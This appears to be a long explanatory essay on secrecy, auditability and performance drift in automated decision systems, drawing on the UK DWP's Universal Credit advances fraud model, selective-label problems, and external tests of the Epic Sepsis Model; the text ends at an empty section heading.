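# Auditability and secrecy in high-stakes automated decision systems

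## What is kept secret in an automated decision system, and from whom?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or organisations, or steers the staff who make them. Benefit agencies use such systems to choose which claims to investigate, lenders to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to raise alarms about patients, and banks to work out how much capital they must hold. The operator is the body that uses the system to make decisions. It sometimes builds the system itself, but often someone else does. Operators and builders commonly keep part of the system secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it works or has stopped working.

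Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment, and in the financial year 2024–25 the department provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. It has used a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's entry in a public register of government algorithms, the model learned from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. A member of staff then reviews the evidence for high-risk requests and approves or declines the advance.

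The cut-off score for "high-risk" is called the threshold. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes the model as giving each claimant a score and flagging scores above the threshold. Each possible request can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each fact the model uses. If s(x) is the score of request x and t is the threshold, the model flags x when s(x) > t. The points where s(x) = t form a surface between the requests the model sends to staff and those it lets through. This surface is the decision boundary, or "the rule" for short. Raising t moves the boundary, and so does any change in how the model computes s.

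Checking whether the line is in the right place requires outcome labels, which record whether each case was truly fraudulent or honest. These are hard to get, and DWP uses a proxy. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same model, defines a referral as correct if staff then refuse the payment, so a wrongful refusal would also count as correct.

Once the cases are labelled, two measures matter most. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged (DWP calls this the "true discovery rate"). Recall is the share of all true cases that the model flags. Suppose 10,000 people ask for an advance, 200 of them fraudulently, and the model flags 500 requests, of which 29 are fraudulent. Precision is 29/500, or 5.8%, and recall is 29/200, or 14.5%.

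Those numbers are invented, but they fit the headline figure in the assessment, where DWP puts the model at 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random comparison sample. In the example that is 5.8% against 2%. If the sample mirrors all requests, a little algebra ties the ratio to recall:

recall = (precision ÷ overall fraud rate) × share of requests flagged = 2.9 × share flagged

A model that flags 5% of requests would catch about 15% of the fraud, and one that flags 20% would catch about 58%. The assessment contains neither the share flagged nor the two rates behind the ratio, and in the register entry the department withholds the "frequency and scale of usage". So a single missing number stands between the reader and recall. (The department describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Unless it reweights the results, that can't mean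 half and half, because the ratio could then never exceed 2.)

There is little other evidence on recall. Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs in a letter that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. Schofield (2025) wrote in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model identified, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department's estimate of fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 alone ranges from nothing to £60 million, so the model may be missing almost nothing, or it may be saving less than £1 for every £30 lost.

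Precision is easier to learn because staff look at the flagged cases anyway. Targeted Case Review is a separate DWP programme that checks Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed under the programme in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected.

### The parts an operator can withhold

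At the extreme, an operator can conceal that a system exists at all. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed a trial of a fraud-detection algorithm in its 2021–22 accounts. Public Law Project, a legal charity, believes this was the first confirmation that the department used machine learning for that purpose (*DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*). The public register of automated systems was meant to help prevent such concealment. It held 33 records in March 2025 and 125 a year later, of which 11 mentioned fraud, according to the count in Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). It's hard to judge whether 11 is too few, because nobody outside government knows how many there should be.

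Once a system's existence is public, its input variables may still be secret. The register entry for the advances model describes them only as "claim characteristics". It also omits the weights, which set how much each input counts, and the threshold. Together, the weights and threshold fix the boundary. DWP also withholds the description, quantity and representativeness of the training data, the past cases from which the model learned what fraud looks like. According to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, an account by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the department has treated even coding languages as too sensitive to release, and now withholds some details that it used to disclose.

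The error record is a separate secret from the rule, because it describes what the rule does and can be disclosed without revealing the rule itself. This model's error record came out slowly, and without the model's weights. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project obtained it through a freedom of information request, and Computer Weekly reported the findings in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Detailed results released in July 2025 showed that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, yet flags on the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP conceded that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it.

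### The people it can shut out

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) defines secrecy as one party's intentional concealment of information from another. Calling information secret therefore means little without saying who it is kept from.

The person being judged usually knows the least. DWP's general privacy policy tells claimants that it may use artificial intelligence against fraud. It is now also trialling a model to pick claims for Targeted Case Review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports the department's position that some of the criteria must stay confidential. Staff who handle a flagged advance aren't told its score or that a model sent it to them. The department withholds this information, and mixes in control cases, to guard against human bias. This probably makes the system easier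 to evaluate, because a reviewer who knew the score might simply agree with it, and the outcome labels would then repeat the model's prediction.

Parts of a system can also be hidden from the operator's own officials. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm in childcare benefit assessments, and it disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Busuioc and colleagues report that wrongly accused families who challenged the results were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. An operator that buys a system under a contract protecting the vendor's secrets may have a similar problem. DWP involved no third party in the advances model, so vendor secrecy cannot explain any lack of access there.

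Regulators and courts can often see more than the public. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at Big Brother Watch, asked DWP for its data protection impact assessments (documents that set out a project's privacy risks) covering machine learning in its fraud intelligence unit. Five documents matched, including one on the advances model. A caseworker from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, viewed the withheld material at the department. When Hurfurt's appeal reached the First-tier Tribunal, the tribunal read the five assessments in full and heard some of the evidence in private. Hurfurt received a summary of that session and had to argue, in the tribunal's phrase, "by inference and with reference to principle". The tribunal rejected his appeal in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

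In closed review, a judge, a regulator or a cleared expert examines secret material without publishing it. It had some effect here. DWP reconsidered its redactions partway through the hearing and released more material, and the tribunal criticised how poorly the documents set out the risks.

A second watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), examined the model more closely. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited the department and saw classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says it is satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and explains that it cannot publish the details.

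So the same model is secret from claimants but at least partly open to a watchdog, which means it can be both secret and auditable. An audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its builder, and only the auditor needs access to carry it out.

A reviewer's stated standard matters as much as its access. The tribunal asked whether publication would help criminals. The IMA asked about discrimination, but its assurance about inputs doesn't settle the question of outcomes, because non-UK nationals were still 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged. Flags on the two groups were correct about equally often. Neither body set out to test whether the model was still good at finding fraud.

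### Withheld rules and unreadable rules

A system is opaque to anyone who cannot inspect it, whatever the cause. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone separates three causes. Some models are so complex that even their engineers can't say why a given input produced a given output. Others would be clear enough to a statistician but not to the claimant or the claimant's lawyer. And sometimes someone has decided to withhold the information. Complexity calls for partial disclosure and testing, lack of training calls for an expert interpreter, and deliberate secrecy calls for someone with the power to ask whether it is justified.

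In practice, the causes of opacity combine. DWP withholds the architecture of the advances model, so an outsider cannot tell whether it is a short formula that a student could follow or something too complex for anyone to read.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, however complex, because people can judge it by its design goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes even when they can't understand its mechanism. Whoever put the system into use must have had reasons to think it fit for purpose, and others can examine those reasons. This seems right in principle, but it helps an outsider only if the operator tested the system and will share the results. Kroll accepts that systems can be opaque to particular observers and attributes this to power.

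### Why operators withhold, and what cryptographers would say

Operators give three main reasons for secrecy. One is to protect trade secrets, because competitors would copy a vendor's valuable model. The American insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it disclosed about nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long elderly patients need care after leaving hospital, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. According to the lawsuit, as Cofone reports it, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Appealed cases are not a random sample, so this is not the tool's error rate. Such a high reversal rate was still a clear warning, and UnitedHealth could have disclosed it without revealing any code.

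Trade secrecy has little bearing on a model that a government department built for itself. DWP relies instead on the crime-prevention exemption in freedom of information law, which covers two different worries. One is gaming, which means changing one's behaviour or data to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure, as when a fraudster rewrites an application to look like an honest one. The First-tier Tribunal compared this to a thief who picks a street without CCTV and called it common sense, but evidence is needed to establish whether hiding a rule stops gaming.

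The other worry is security against attacks on computers and data. Naming the software a department runs can help intruders find known weaknesses, and Hurfurt never disputed that such details should stay secret. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported that the department had to take benefit services offline after an attack that the prime minister attributed to AI tools. But a reason to hide a list of software doesn't justify hiding an error rate, and the register entry cites the same exemption for everything from the model's name to the quantity of its training data.

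In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and machines. The key, a short piece of information that correspondents share and can change at will, stays secret. Kerckhoffs argued that too many people in an army hold the equipment for it to stay secret, and that the enemy might capture it in any engagement.

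*Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern form of the principle, which is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone. Designers should treat everything else as public knowledge that the enemy already has, though the principle does not require them to publish it. Petitcolas draws a wider lesson that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

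This does not apply directly to the advances model, because a fraud rule can need secrecy without being a bad rule. Knowing how a good cipher works does not let anyone read the messages, because the key is separate and almost any randomly chosen key will do. In a fraud rule, the boundary itself may be what the adversary wants. Someone who knows which requests score just under the threshold knows what to write on the form. The operator also can't replace a leaked boundary with a random one, since most boundaries would be useless for telling fraudulent requests from honest ones.

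The analogy holds in some cases. DWP can announce that it checks some low-risk requests at random without helping fraudsters, as long as it doesn't reveal which ones. The random selection acts as the key. How much of the rest of a decision system can be made public as safely will vary from case to case.

### The claim to test

Critics of secret systems often go further than calling secrecy unfair. They argue that nobody can show that a decision boundary is losing accuracy without being able to inspect it. This loss can happen even if nobody changes the boundary, because the world it was fitted to has changed, which is called drift.

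People who see neither the boundary nor the outcome labels must rely on the operator's account. Busuioc and colleagues warn that such an account is open to manipulation when the keeper of the secret curates it and nobody outside checks it. The claim "around 3 times more effective" is an account of this kind. Even an honest operator could repeat it every year while precision and the overall fraud rate fell in proportion.

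Kroll's point about outcomes supports the other side. In its register entry, DWP commits to retraining the model after any "significant reduction in performance". To do that, it must be able to detect a reduction, which depends more on having labelled cases than on having a readable formula. Whether the claim holds also depends on what "nobody" and "inspect" mean. "Nobody" might mean the public, or it might include the operator and every regulator. "Inspect" might mean reading the weights or only checking results. Evidence that would persuade a department's own analysts may be unavailable to a claimant who has to show it to a tribunal.

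## How can an unchanged decision rule get worse without anyone noticing?

A decision rule can stay exactly as its builder left it and still make more mistakes each year, because the cases that reach it change. To state this precisely, let f be the rule, x the facts of a case and y the true answer. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that is 0 when the rule gets the case right and higher when it gets it wrong. At any time t, cases and their true answers follow some probability distribution P_t. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, define the rule's error at time t as its expected loss under that distribution:

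R_t = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P_t

If every mistake counts as 1, R_t is the share of cases the rule gets wrong. The rule f does not change over time, so any rise in R_t must come from a change in the distribution.

### What can change around a rule

The distribution splits into two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x)

Here P_t(x) describes which cases arrive, and P_t(y | x) describes how likely each answer is for a case with those facts. In covariate shift, only the mix of cases changes. A rule that has always done badly on self-employed claimants will do worse overall if they make up a larger share of applicants. In concept drift, P_t(y | x) changes, so a claim with the same facts on the form becomes more or less likely to be fraudulent. Fraudsters can cause this by learning to file claims that look honest.

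There can also be label shift, where the target becomes more or less common but looks the same as before. If fraud doubles but fraudulent claims keep their usual features, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Real changes usually mix all of these kinds of shift.

A change in how common the predicted outcome was accounts for most of the decline in one of the largest studies of a medical score's performance over time. The US Veterans Health Administration ranks more than five million patients a year by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans with the original formula and compared them with the patients' outcomes. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, precision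 at the top-tenth cut-off fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The researchers found no significant change up to the 2018 scores. About a third of the fall came between the 2019 and 2020 scores, the period they used to isolate the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Overall accuracy did not reveal the decline. It was 89.87% in both the first and last years, calculated by adding the correct flags to the correct non-flags in the study's yearly figures. The decline happened because the score is a percentile, so it always puts a tenth of patients in the top tenth, while the share who went into hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. Recall stayed close to 48%.

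Precision would have dropped to about 14.4% even if recall had stayed at its 2016 level, according to the formula that linked precision and recall for the benefit advances model. The score therefore arguably ranks patients about as well as it ever did, but that doesn't help staff who work from the list of flagged patients, and the drop in precision distorted at least one official measure. The health service tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Over the same period, the share of those palliative care patients who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

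An unchanged model doesn't always get worse. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021. The two data sets held about 370,000 cases. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. It didn't change significantly for any model at either hospital, and a separate analysis found no loss of clinical usefulness.

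Yet at one of the hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while sepsis stayed at about 1.7% of cases. Even if the model had flagged every patient with sepsis, its precision could not have exceeded 14% in 2018 or 10% in 2021. The researchers think the likely cause was an increase in the number of observations in patient records. Records also grew at the other hospital, but the share of patients with sepsis alerts stayed near 13%. Whether a rule has decayed can therefore depend on the site and on which measure is monitored.

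### What the logs cannot show

All of these findings depend on outcome labels, which the researchers had for every patient, flagged or not. Most operators have to wait for theirs. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Until then, an operator's logs show the facts of each case and what the rule did with them, but not whether the decision was correct.

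For one kind of drift this cannot work, and the argument is short. Imagine two worlds in which the same claims arrive in the same proportions. In world A, every claim with a certain combination of facts is honest. In world B, a third of those claims are fraudulent. The rule computes its output from the facts alone, so it treats each claim identically in both worlds and the two logs have the same distribution. But the rule's error is

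R = Σ P(x) P(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y), summed over every x and y

and this contains P(y | x), which differs between the worlds and leaves no trace in either log. Any calculation that uses only the log must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Collecting more logs doesn't help.

Solozobov tested drift monitors on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. The monitors, which tracked the inputs and the scores, reacted strongly when Solozobov altered the applicants' data. When he altered only the repayment outcomes, the readings of all four monitors stayed the same in every period. This result was certain in advance, since the monitors take no outcomes as input, but it illustrates that a steady reading does not show that the scores still predict repayment. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit: without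 labels, software can detect drift only if the inputs change too. Fraudsters have good reason to exploit this limit, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes evasion attacks in which the pattern of fraud changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. Suppose an analyst knows the full distribution of past cases, including their true answers, and the distribution of new cases without their answers. The analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases if and only if some further assumption uniquely determines the new P(y | x), the probability of each answer given a case's features. Estimating a rule's accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible rule.

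Two assumptions get around this. Under pure covariate shift, P(y | x) is unchanged, so an analyst can reweight the old labelled cases to match the new mix. Under pure label shift, P(x | y) is unchanged, so the analyst can work out how common the target must have become to produce the new mix. Either method works if its assumption holds, but the analyst can't tell from the log which one does, and the two methods can give very different answers.

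Here is an invented case. Last year 20% of claims came from self-employed people. Of those, 40% were fraudulent, against 5% of all other claims, which makes 12% overall. This year 30% of claims come from self-employed people, and that is all the log shows. Under covariate shift, the fraud rate is now

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 5% = 15.5%

Under label shift, the make-up of each group stays fixed instead. Last year two-thirds of fraudulent claims and 13.6% of honest ones came from the self-employed, so the new fraud rate q must satisfy

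0.667q + 0.136(1 − q) = 0.30

which gives a q of about 31%. The same log supports two estimates, one twice the other. Garg and colleagues show with a similar example that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

Their own method estimates accuracy from a model's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the model's accuracy on those cases, then uses the share of new cases above it as the accuracy estimate. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on standard image and text benchmarks, but stress that it too must fail for some shifts. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) relied on agreement between classifiers instead, assuming that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right. Its estimates came within a few percentage points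 of the true accuracy on four data sets. Such methods are useful for ordinary drift but weakest against a new fraud that imitates honest claims, because models trained on the old frauds will probably all classify it as honest with high confidence.

Monitoring without labels does catch changes that disturb the inputs. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a model that predicts deaths among patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The detector picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and outcome data then confirmed that the model had become worse for several groups of patients. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third test. It also found none for the pandemic as a whole, though it detected the first wave in April 2020.

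Problems in the data supply can also give early warning. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at one large Russian healthcare organisation while their parameters and thresholds stayed the same. Missing inputs and late data tended to appear before the outcome figures showed a problem. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event happens, often worsened before the models' ability to rank patients did.

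Operators can also test a rule against drift that hasn't happened yet. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) build a statistical replica of the process that generates the data, weaken one relationship in it step by step, and record the point at which the classifier's performance falls below an acceptable level. This shows how much drift a rule could tolerate, but not how much has occurred. Shifts in a model's predictions don't by themselves establish that it has got worse either, according to a review of the field, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). An alarm from the logs is therefore a good reason to find the correct answers for some cases and check the predictions against them.

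### How a fraud rule can lose half its recall

Many operators learn the true answer only for cases the rule picked out. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its rule flags 2,000 claims, and staff investigate all of them and find that 1,000 are fraudulent. Then a new kind of fraud that the rule never flags raises the number of fraudulent claims to 4,000.

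| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Claims flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraud among flagged claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraud among unflagged claims | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 25% |
| Fraud expected in 1,000 random unflagged claims | about 10 | about 31 |

The agency's records show 2,000 investigations and 1,000 frauds in each year, so precision is still 50%. Recall has halved, but the agency can't calculate it without knowing how many of the other 98,000 claims are fraudulent. The records are consistent with any recall from about 1% (1,000/99,000), if all of those claims are fraudulent, to 100% (1,000/1,000), if none are. Both extremes are implausible, but the agency can't narrow the range without assumptions or evidence from outside these records.

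This is the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It traces a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, to 1983, when Begg and Greenes showed that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients go on to have the definitive test. Lakkaraju's main example was bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past decisions to detain people thus prevent anyone from observing the outcomes that a risk score is supposed to predict. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the system it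 is meant to improve on.

The fraud agency learns about its false alarms but not about the fraud it misses. Lenders have the reverse problem, because they find out which accepted borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Every statistical correction for selection needs an assumption about the missing answers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that without one, the data don't determine even a model's average loss. If past decisions depended only on facts in the file, an analyst can try to adjust for those facts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this approach fails if a caseworker also acted on something nobody recorded, such as an applicant's manner on the telephone.

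A sharp threshold creates a further difficulty even when the file is complete. Only claims above the threshold have labels, so the analyst has no labelled claims below it to give extra weight to and has to extrapolate from the flagged ones. In the fraud example, that means assuming the unflagged claims still follow the old pattern, but the new fraud consists of claims that don't follow it.

### What a random sample buys

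Staff can detect the decline by investigating a random sample of claims that the rule did not flag. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about 10 frauds before the change (1,000 ÷ 98,000 is roughly 1%) and about 31 after it (3,000 ÷ 98,000 is roughly 3%). These counts will vary by chance, but in 19 samples out of 20 the first would fall between about 4 and 17 and the second between about 20 and 41, so the two situations are hard to confuse.

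The agency can also use the count to estimate recall. Finding 31 frauds in the sample suggests about 3,040 among all the unflagged claims, which puts recall at 1,000/4,040, or about 25%. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 19% and 33%. That range is wide, but much narrower than 1% to 100%.

The sample increases the number of investigations the agency must carry out by half, and at least 97% of the people it selects will be honest. A smaller sample may not reveal the change. Among 100 claims, an agency would find about one fraud before the change and three after it, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Tax authorities have long accepted this kind of burden by auditing some returns at random.

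Evidence from lending suggests that the true labels are worth paying for. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, which showed how the full range of applicants would repay. They confirmed that testing a credit model only on applicants a lender had already accepted gives misleading results. A popular remedy, guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants and training on the guesses, had only modest potential to improve a model. Using prior knowledge to correct the evaluation did better, and raised estimated profit by about 8% when the lender used it to decide how many applicants to accept. Assumptions can therefore help, but the researchers needed the random loans to find out which ones did. Such data are scarce, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* names only one earlier research group that had anything similar.

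Recent statistical work tries to get more information from each label. Zhang and colleagues use a second model to predict the answers for many unlabelled cases, then use a small set of true labels to measure and remove the bias in those predictions. Their monitor raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on the rule's average error since deployment exceeds the upper limit on its original error by more than a set tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, however the world has changed and however bad the predictions are. Methods that use no true labels can guarantee this only under hard-to-check assumptions about the model's confidence.

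The guarantee covers the cases now arriving only if the cases with true labels are a random sample of them. With a thousand labels from flagged claims, the guarantee would cover only flagged claims.

Reading the code would not have revealed the decay in the fraud example, because the code is the same in both years and treats any given claim the same way. An expert reading it might notice that the rule ignores some feature of claims and suspect that a fraudster could exploit this, but that suspicion would have been just as reasonable before the new fraud began. Learning that recall had fallen from 50% to 25% required outcome labels from beyond the boundary. With those labels and a record of which claims the rule had flagged, someone who had never seen the code could have calculated the drop.

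### When the rule shapes its own evidence

In the example, the rule's choices only hide the decay, but they can also make it worse if the operator updates the rule with the data those choices produce. Predictive policing is the standard case of such a feedback loop. A model sends officers to a neighbourhood, the officers record the crime they find there, and the records go back into the model as evidence that the neighbourhood needs officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proved that this can send police back to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. The paper also showed how to adjust the model's inputs, without access to its workings, so that it could learn the true rates.

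*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) found that some kinds of feedback loop reduce bias. But selective labels make a loop hard to escape, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of type A and one in ten of type B, and the lender's model has a single adjustable number θ, from 0 to some maximum, that sets how strongly it favours type B. With full information the best value is 0, which accepts everyone. At any value above 0, the lender accepts only type B. These borrowers all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to its maximum, even if the applicants themselves don't change. Type A applicants never get a loan, so they can't show that the model is wrong.

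Many operators promise to retrain a model when its performance drops, as DWP has for the advances model. If the new training data contain only cases the old rule selected, retraining can confirm the old mistakes, and the performance figures will look healthy throughout.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a plausible range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training against the worst case within it. They prove a limit on how much the result of one round of this training can differ from the result with full labels. The limit grows with the share of applicants who have no label and with the width of the ranges. In simulated lending, the method came close to matching training with complete labels. However, a lender that knows nothing about rejected applicants must use a range from 0 to 1, and the limit then guarantees little, for the same reason that the fraud agency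 could not tell where between 1% and 100% its recall lay.

### What secrecy adds to the problem

In the fraud example, the agency could read every line of its own rule but still missed the change because it never looked at unflagged claims. Secrecy played no part in that failure, but it makes such changes harder for anyone else to notice.

Outsiders who suspect a problem need to know which cases to sample. A journalist may learn from criminal trials that a new fraud is spreading, but can't tell whether the rule catches it without knowing which claims the rule flagged. An academic who measured the total amount of fraud would have the same problem, because calculating recall, the share of fraud the rule catches, requires knowing which fraudulent claims it flagged. If outsiders knew roughly where the rule's decision boundary lies, they could focus on unflagged claims that resemble the new fraud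 and would need to sample far fewer.

Outsiders to a secret system also can't tell whether its results changed because the world changed or because the rule did. The researchers who studied the two German hospitals could attribute the rise in sepsis alerts to changing records because they had built the models and kept them fixed. A patient group that saw alerts rise from 12% to 17% under a secret system would have to consider that someone had lowered the threshold or replaced the model. Kopanitsa left out any system whose operators had retrained it or changed its threshold, which an outsider to a secret system can't do.

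Knowing when a rule was last fitted to data is also very useful. The builders of the veterans' score fitted it to data from 2016, and the health service began using it in January 2019. Anyone who knew those dates could have asked in 2020 whether a formula from before the pandemic still worked, even without knowing its coefficients.

Operators may also "have reasons to avoid random checks, though this is harder to document. The checks take staff away from cases that probably contain fraud, annoy honest people, and may show that the system misses more than anyone had admitted. An operator that must publish its recall has to do them anyway, but one that can keep the figure secret may find it easier not to measure it. These incentives don't prove that any particular operator has behaved this way, though DWP's lack of a formal random enquiry programme for benefit advances is consistent with it.

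DWP may still have some of the labels it would need, from the low-risk control cases that its staff review. Its published ratio of 2.9 could serve as a warning if the department updated it every year and also published the share of requests flagged. In the fraud example, precision stays at 50% while the overall fraud rate rises from 2% to 4%, so the ratio of precision to the fraud rate falls from 25 to 12.5. Multiplying each ratio by the 2% of claims that the rule flags gives the recall, which falls from 50% to 25%.

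An outsider could do the same calculation from five counts: how many cases arrived, how many the rule flagged, how many flagged cases were fraudulent, how many unflagged cases staff checked at random, and how many frauds they found in those checks. None of these counts contains the rule's input variables, weights or thresholds.

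## What did hospitals find when they tested a sepsis model they could not inspect?

A hospital can learn what an algorithm missed more easily than a fraud agency can, because staff usually notice patients who fall seriously ill whether or not an alarm went off. Researchers have used this advantage to test the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction tools in American medicine. Epic Systems, a leading supplier to US hospitals, includes the model with its electronic records software. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure at first that a patient has it.

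Epic released the first version in 2018. Every 15 minutes it turns a patient's record (vital signs, laboratory results, medication, other illnesses and so on) into a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The formula is a penalised logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, each x is a fact from the record and each b is that fact's weight. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, so that the formula relies less on coincidences in the training data. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021).

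The researchers treated the model as proprietary and opaque. Epic disputed this in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy and training on a company website. By that account, the formula was hidden from patients, the public and most outside researchers, but not from the hospitals that bought it. Epic offered customers information about the training, but not the training records themselves.

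Epic's accuracy figures were also behind a customer login. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is a shorter name for AUROC, the ranking measure from the German hospital study. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with patient outcomes for 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below the range Epic had reported.

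At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 septic patients, a recall of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Its precision was 12%, meaning that 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Alerting on 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model caught a little under twice as many as chance would.

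Even that flatters it as an early warning, since doctors had already spotted many of these patients. Only 183 of the septic patients it caught had not received antibiotics in good time. The researchers pointed out that this was just 7% of all the septic patients. Epic's spokesperson, in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, presented the same 183 as people whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Both readings are fair, and the choice between them depends on what an alert costs. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays for each such patient. (The article also gives 63% as the share of at-risk patients the model identifies, which confuses the AUC with recall.)

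### When does sepsis begin?

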